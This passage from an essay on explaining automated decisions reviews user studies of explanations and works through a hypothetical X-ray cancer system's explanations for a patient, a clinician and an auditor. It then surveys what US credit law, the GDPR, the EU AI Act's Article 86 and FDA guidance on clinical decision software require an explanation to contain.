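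Babakov and colleagues then recruited 124 members of the public for what they describe as the largest study of its kind. After a short lesson on Bayesian networks, participants took a quiz and read a prediction about a car accident, first without an explanation and then with one. Most agreed that the explanation was clear, helped them understand the prediction and increased their trust in it.

The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the prediction a second time. The researchers also excluded 36 people, 25 of them for low quiz scores, so the ratings come from those who understood the lesson best. Higher trust is not necessarily a good result either, because the study did not test whether people trusted correct predictions more than incorrect ones.

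The quiz results are more useful for deciding how to mark causal information. The quiz showed a network with an arrow from smoking to lung cancer and asked which causal statement was true. Of 121 people, 102 answered correctly, 10 answered that shortness of breath causes lung cancer, and 7 answered that lung cancer causes smoking. So some readers will get the direction wrong from a diagram alone, even just after a lesson.

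Participants also asked how much each fact had contributed and where the starting probabilities came from. These questions are about the system, so more information about the causes of car accidents would not answer them.

Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable agency*, studied which details people want to keep in an explanation. Their system explains a logic program's conclusions about ships and the weather, for example that a vessel was fishing illegally. It can shorten an explanation in three stages, each removing one type of information. The researchers tested it with 123 members of the public and five industry experts.

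People generally preferred the more complex explanations, but without the low-level logical steps. They valued explanations whose causes fit together, and gave lower ratings to those that included common knowledge or unnecessary background. Experts did not need the background, and it was unclear when other people did.

Blom and colleagues use "causal information" to mean whatever led the program to its conclusion, so their study does not show whether people want causes that a system did not use. Preferences are also an uncertain guide to what is useful. The researchers cite earlier experiments in which people preferred more detailed explanations even when they thought the details were causally irrelevant.

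### Three readers of one cancer report

The hypothetical X-ray system reports cancer for a smoker with an abnormal X-ray. The patient, a clinician and an auditor of the hospital's software all want an explanation.

To apply Wallis and Shortliffe's rules, suppose the patient's medical expertise is 2, the auditor's is 3 and the clinician's is 8. Smoking leads to lung cancer through three steps, each with a made-up complexity rating, and no step is important enough to include in the explanation for its importance alone.

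| Step | Complexity | Patient | Auditor | Clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful chemicals reach the lungs | 2 | Shown | | |
| Genes in lung cells mutate | 8 | | | Shown |
| Cells grow out of control | 4 | Shown | Shown | |

Each reader gets an account they can follow, but only the patient is likely to want it. The clinician has to decide what to do next, but gets an explanation of genetics. The auditor gets a simplified account of cancer and learns nothing about the software. The rules help set the level of detail, but only after someone has decided that the reader needs to know how smoking causes cancer.

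Halpern and Pearl's definition requires us to specify what we are explaining. Suppose it is the system's report that a patient has cancer. A clinician who knows that the system reports cancer only in smokers with abnormal X-rays can infer from the report that the patient smokes and has an abnormal X-ray, like the doctor in the paresis example. A patient who knows neither the rule nor the X-ray result needs to be told both. An auditor who has the patient's record but doesn't know the rule needs to be told the rule, but under the fourth condition there is again no new fact to cite.

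An explanation of the cancer itself fails the first condition for all three readers, because nobody is certain that there is a cancer. In every 1,000 smokers, 135 have abnormal X-rays, but 45 of those do not have the disease. Of the other 90, about 9 would have developed it even if they had not smoked, assuming that smoking never prevents cancer. Telling all 135 that smoking had given them cancer would be wrong in 54 cases, or 40%. The hospital should wait for a biopsy. Even then, smoking would be what Halpern and Pearl call a partial explanation, because it caused the disease in about 90% of smokers who have it.

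Harding and colleagues start from what each reader has to decide. For the patient, the chance of a false alarm matters in deciding whether to have more tests, and the fact that smoking causes cancer matters in deciding whether to stop smoking.

The most useful causal information for the clinician is what else makes X-rays look abnormal, even though the system does not use this information. If the likely alternative to cancer is a random technical fault, repeating the X-ray makes sense. A second abnormal result would raise the probability of cancer from 67% to about 97%, and a normal one would lower it to about 17%. If the alternative is an old scar, a second X-ray would show the scar again, so the clinician should order a different test.

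The auditor has to decide whether the hospital should rely on the system, and needs its complete rule, its error rate and the source of its causal assumptions.

If a hospital has to write one explanation without knowing who will read it, Harding and colleagues suggest citing the factor that would most often let someone change the outcome. Suppose 20% of patients smoke, which means that about 7% of all patients have abnormal X-rays. Changing the X-ray result would change the system's report for the 20% who smoke, while changing the smoking entry would change it only for the 7% with abnormal X-rays. The explanation should therefore start with the X-ray, but it should also mention smoking, because readers may otherwise conclude that smoking made no difference.

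Suitable explanations for the three readers might be:

- **Patient:** "The system reported cancer because your X-ray is abnormal and you smoke. It would not have done so without both. About one in three people with this result do not have cancer, so you need another test. The abnormal X-ray is a sign of possible cancer, not a cause. Smoking does cause lung cancer, according to medical research."
- **Clinician:** "Smoker, abnormal X-ray: probability of cancer 67%. With a normal X-ray it would be 1%, and for a non-smoker 15%. The system did not examine what the abnormality looks like. Not used by the system: scars and technical faults can also make an X-ray abnormal."
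- **Auditor:** "The system reports cancer if the probability is above 50%, which happens only for smokers with abnormal X-rays. One in three of these reports is wrong. The designers based the arrow from smoking to cancer on medical research. The system's results do not test the direction of that arrow."

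## What do laws require an explanation to contain?

The law sometimes determines what banks and hospitals must include in an explanation. Doshi-Velez and colleagues found little consistency in when US law requires an explanation, and the laws that require one also differ in what it must contain. US credit law, European Union law and the US rules for medical software all call for information about how the system or its user reached the conclusion. Only the medical rules also call for knowledge about the subject matter, and only in some cases.

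### Credit decisions in the United States

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give its specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Regulation B sets out the details, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes an official commentary on it. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*:

- The reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".
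- A lender that uses a scoring system may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.
- It must disclose such a factor even if the applicant may not see the connection with creditworthiness. The example is "age of automobile".
- It need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough, without adding that the period was too short.

This duty requires an explanation to be faithful, but not to include causal information. A lender whose system lowers applicants' scores because of the age of their car must disclose that. But it need not say whether owning a car of that age causes missed payments or is only correlated with them, or even whether the car was too old or too new.

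The rules require a lender's reasons to come from the step that actually led to the refusal. Some lenders score an application first and then have an employee review it. If the score leads to the refusal, the reasons must come from the score. If the application passes and the employee then refuses it, the reasons must come from the employee's review, even if the score covered the same facts. So a bank that refuses someone for low income before reading their bankruptcy record should not give the bankruptcy as a reason, even though changing details of the application and comparing the decisions could never show that the bank had not read the record.

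The commentary is less strict about how lenders pick the principal reasons. One acceptable method is to find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who only just passed. Another compares the applicant with everyone who applied. Suppose a lender requires 100 points and an applicant has 70:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
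|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 35 | 50 | 40 |
| Length of residence | 15 | 20 | 30 |
| Age of automobile | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 100 | 90 |

If the lender gives two reasons, the first method picks income (15 points short) and age of automobile (10 short). The second picks length of residence (15 short) and income (5 short). Both notices would comply, because the lender scored all three factors.

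Suppose that nobody can get more than 60 points for income or 40 for either of the other factors. A perfect score for income or residence would bring this applicant's total to only 95 points, and a perfect score for the car would bring it to only 90, so no single change would have reversed the refusal. An applicant who reads "income" on the notice may well assume that a higher income would have been enough, and the lender has no duty to correct them. Regulation B therefore requires less than counterfactual faithfulness, because lenders must be truthful about which factors counted but don't have to say what would have changed the result. Barocas and colleagues discuss such "principal reasons" together with counterfactual explanations because both pick out a few factors from many.

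### Do the rules for complex algorithms still stand?

The CFPB issued two circulars on lenders that use AI. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it held that lenders that base decisions on complex algorithms owe applicants the same reasons, even if the lenders do not understand their own models well enough to provide them.

The second circular, which the CFPB (2024) released in 2023 and later published in the Federal Register, dealt with vague or inaccurate reasons. The CFPB thought that if an algorithm refused an applicant because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be a lawful reason to give, even if the lender believed that the profession mattered because it affected future earnings. A lender that cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped would probably have to name the type of shop or give similar details, since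 "purchasing history" would be too vague.

The profession example is a real-world version of the argument against adding causal knowledge. "Insufficient projected income" describes a plausible link between a profession and missed payments. Giving that reason instead of the profession would make the decision sound more sensible and would hide that the algorithm had used the profession.

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on May 12, 2025. According to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, the CFPB described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" but decided not to enforce or rely on the guidance in the meantime. In July 2026, a trade column, National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, reported CFPB guidance that machine-learning models do not relieve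 lenders of their disclosure duties, but it may have been describing the older guidance.

The withdrawal did not change lenders' legal duties, because the circulars were policy statements that imposed no legal requirements. The rules they interpreted remain, and Regulation B still forbids a lender from ticking the closest reason on a sample form if that was not the factor it used. The CFPB amended Regulation B with effect from July 21, 2026, but the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) do not concern the notices in which lenders give their reasons. One of them removes the "effects test", which let people challenge a lending practice because of its unequal results. Applicants who suspect discrimination now have less use for statistics under Regulation B, so the lender's stated reasons matter more to them.

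Colorado will go further from January 1, 2027, when banks there will have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan or account, and give them a way to correct errors (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). This will help someone whose file contains a mistake, but a complete list of data doesn't show which items affected the decision.

### Automated decisions in the European Union

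The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In the leading case on what this means, a customer in Austria could not get a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. She asked how the assessment worked, and an Austrian court found that the company had not told her enough.

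In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand, according to the passage quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. Handing over the algorithm would not meet this requirement. If the company objects that explaining the procedure would reveal trade secrets, proceedings can take place behind closed doors, as described in Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

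The Court also suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result. Such information is very close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017. The Court offered this as one possible way to make an explanation clear enough, so companies may be able to comply in other ways.

A counterfactual alone may not meet the duty to describe the procedure. Two banks that check income and bankruptcy in different orders can give every applicant the same result, so the same counterfactuals would be true of both banks even though their procedures differ.

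The Court's suggestion also does not specify which other facts should change along with the one in question. The most natural reading is that the company changes an entry in the data and runs the system again. The company would then give Beckers's loan applicant the higher of the two target incomes, because the lower one depends on how income affects savings, which the Court did not ask companies to explain.

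### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. It applies when an organization bases a decision on the output of certain "high-risk" AI systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization must clearly explain the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision (activeMind.legal, *Article 86*).

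Article 86 can apply when an employee makes the final decision, whereas the GDPR's rules on automated decisions mainly concern those made without meaningful human involvement. If a loan officer refuses an applicant after seeing an AI system's score, the explanation should cover the score, how much weight the officer gave it, and what else affected the decision. The article does not mention counterfactuals or the causes of what the system predicts.

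It is unclear whether people can use this right yet. In July 2026, the European Union amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems. It did not postpone Article 86, so that article began to apply on August 2, 2026, the date A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives for the provisions that the EU had not postponed.

Article 86 covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The rules that classify those systems as high-risk will not apply until December 2, 2027. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the same date for the duties of their developers and users. In December 2026, an applicant could argue that a system's being on the list is enough for Article 86 to apply, and a lender could reply that no system is legally high-risk yet.

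The lender could also argue that, on a literal reading of the amended Act, its existing system is exempt from Article 86 even after December 2027. For systems already on the market before the high-risk rules start, the Act generally applies only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2, 2030. Until a court settles these points, the GDPR is the safer basis for demanding an explanation of a fully automated refusal.

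Article 86 would not cover most diagnostic systems. The AI Act usually treats them as high-risk because they are medical devices, which fall under a different list, Annex I.

### Medical software in the United States

US law treats much of the software that helps doctors make decisions as a medical device, which brings it under the oversight of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Some software is exempt if it meets four criteria. In the newest version of its guidance, dated January 29, 2026, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets them as follows:

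1. The software does not analyze medical images or certain signals from the body or from laboratory tests.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or published clinical studies.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing their judgment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

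The fourth criterion concerns explanation. Software that fails it counts as a device. It is still legal, but the FDA may have to review it before doctors can use it. The guidance is not binding, and developers can satisfy the criterion in ways other than those the FDA recommends.

The FDA recommends telling the doctor what the software is for, what information it needs and why that information is relevant. The doctor should also get a plain-language account of how the software reaches its recommendations, the data behind the software, and the results of any studies that tested it. For each patient, the software should show the relevant facts and point out anything missing or unexpected.

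Whether this includes clinical literature depends on what the software used. One of the FDA's examples ranks chemotherapy drugs by searching a database of clinical studies. It meets the fourth criterion because the doctor receives:

- the full reports of the studies it relied on, and how the developers selected them
- a short summary of each study's strength, such as its number of patients
- the studies that most closely match this patient
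- the basis of the ranking
- warnings from the drugs' official labels

A similar program for depression treatments fails. It shows the doctor which facts about the patient it used, but does not provide the full studies, identify those that best match the patient, or include considerations such as the label warnings.

The studies in these examples are the ones the software used to make its recommendation. In Wallat and colleagues' terms, the FDA wants faithful citations. A list of articles that the software found after choosing a drug would not show the doctor how it made the choice. In a third example, which needs no such studies, the software suggests follow-up options for a patient with lung disease based on age and daily steps. It provides an explanation of how it analyzes these data and compares the patient with similar people in its database.

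The program could rank drugs by patients' reported outcomes without using the drug warnings, but the doctor should still see the warnings before deciding. Warnings often describe what a drug can do to a patient, so they are domain causal information of the kind that MYCIN's tetracycline rule left out. But the FDA does not ask for a full account of how each drug works. A doctor choosing between treatments needs to know about a dangerous side effect more than how the drug causes it.

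Software that recommends follow-up after a mammogram is another example that fails. Its developers disclose that they trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, but not which facts it takes from the patient's record or which key variables influenced its recommendation. The doctor therefore knows a good deal about the software in general but very little about why it made this recommendation.

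The invented X-ray system would probably not be exempt. It could meet the first criterion if a radiologist supplied the word "abnormal", but not if the software examined the X-ray itself. It would still have trouble with the third criterion, because the FDA accepts a single suggested diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable, and one in three of this system's cancer reports is wrong. Software that warns of sepsis fails to qualify because a doctor who has to act at once has no time to review its reasoning, however good the explanation.

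### Why the rules differ

| Rules | Actual reasons | What would have changed the result | Causes in the subject matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| US credit law | Required | Not required | Not required |
| GDPR, as the Court interprets it | Required, as the procedure applied | Suggested | Not required |
| Article 86 | Main elements of the decision and the AI system's role | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
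| FDA guidance | Recommended | Not mentioned | Recommended where relevant, such as drug warnings |

Much of this pattern makes sense given what people are supposed to do with the explanation. The GDPR gives people the right to contest certain automated decisions, and the CFPB described US credit notices as a way to detect discrimination and correct lenders' mistakes. To do these things, people need to know what the lender relied on. If "age of automobile" appears on a notice, the applicant can check whether the lender has the right car on file. A theory of why some car owners miss payments would not help the applicant do this, and it could make an objectionable reason look respectable.

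Doctors are in a different position because they share responsibility for the treatment. They must decide whether a recommendation suits this patient, and they have the training to judge a clinical study. They need to know how strong the evidence is, whether it came from similar patients, and what harm the drug might do. Knowing how to make the software recommend another drug is of little use to them in itself. Doctors' different position is also why the FDA's exemption covers only software for health professionals. Software that gives such recommendations to patients is a medical device even if it explains them well.

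A law's purpose only partly explains what it requires companies to disclose, since trade secrets and the cost of compliance also limit disclosure. Nor does purpose explain why the law gives so little help to people who want to improve their position, since Congress intended to help them when it amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes legislative history that gives "short residence in the area" as an example of a reason applicants would benefit from knowing. Yet a lender today is allowed to write just "length of residence". The Court of Justice's suggestion would be more useful, because it could give applicants a target. But they would still have to find out for themselves which actions would reach it, and whether those actions would change anything else the lender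 considers.
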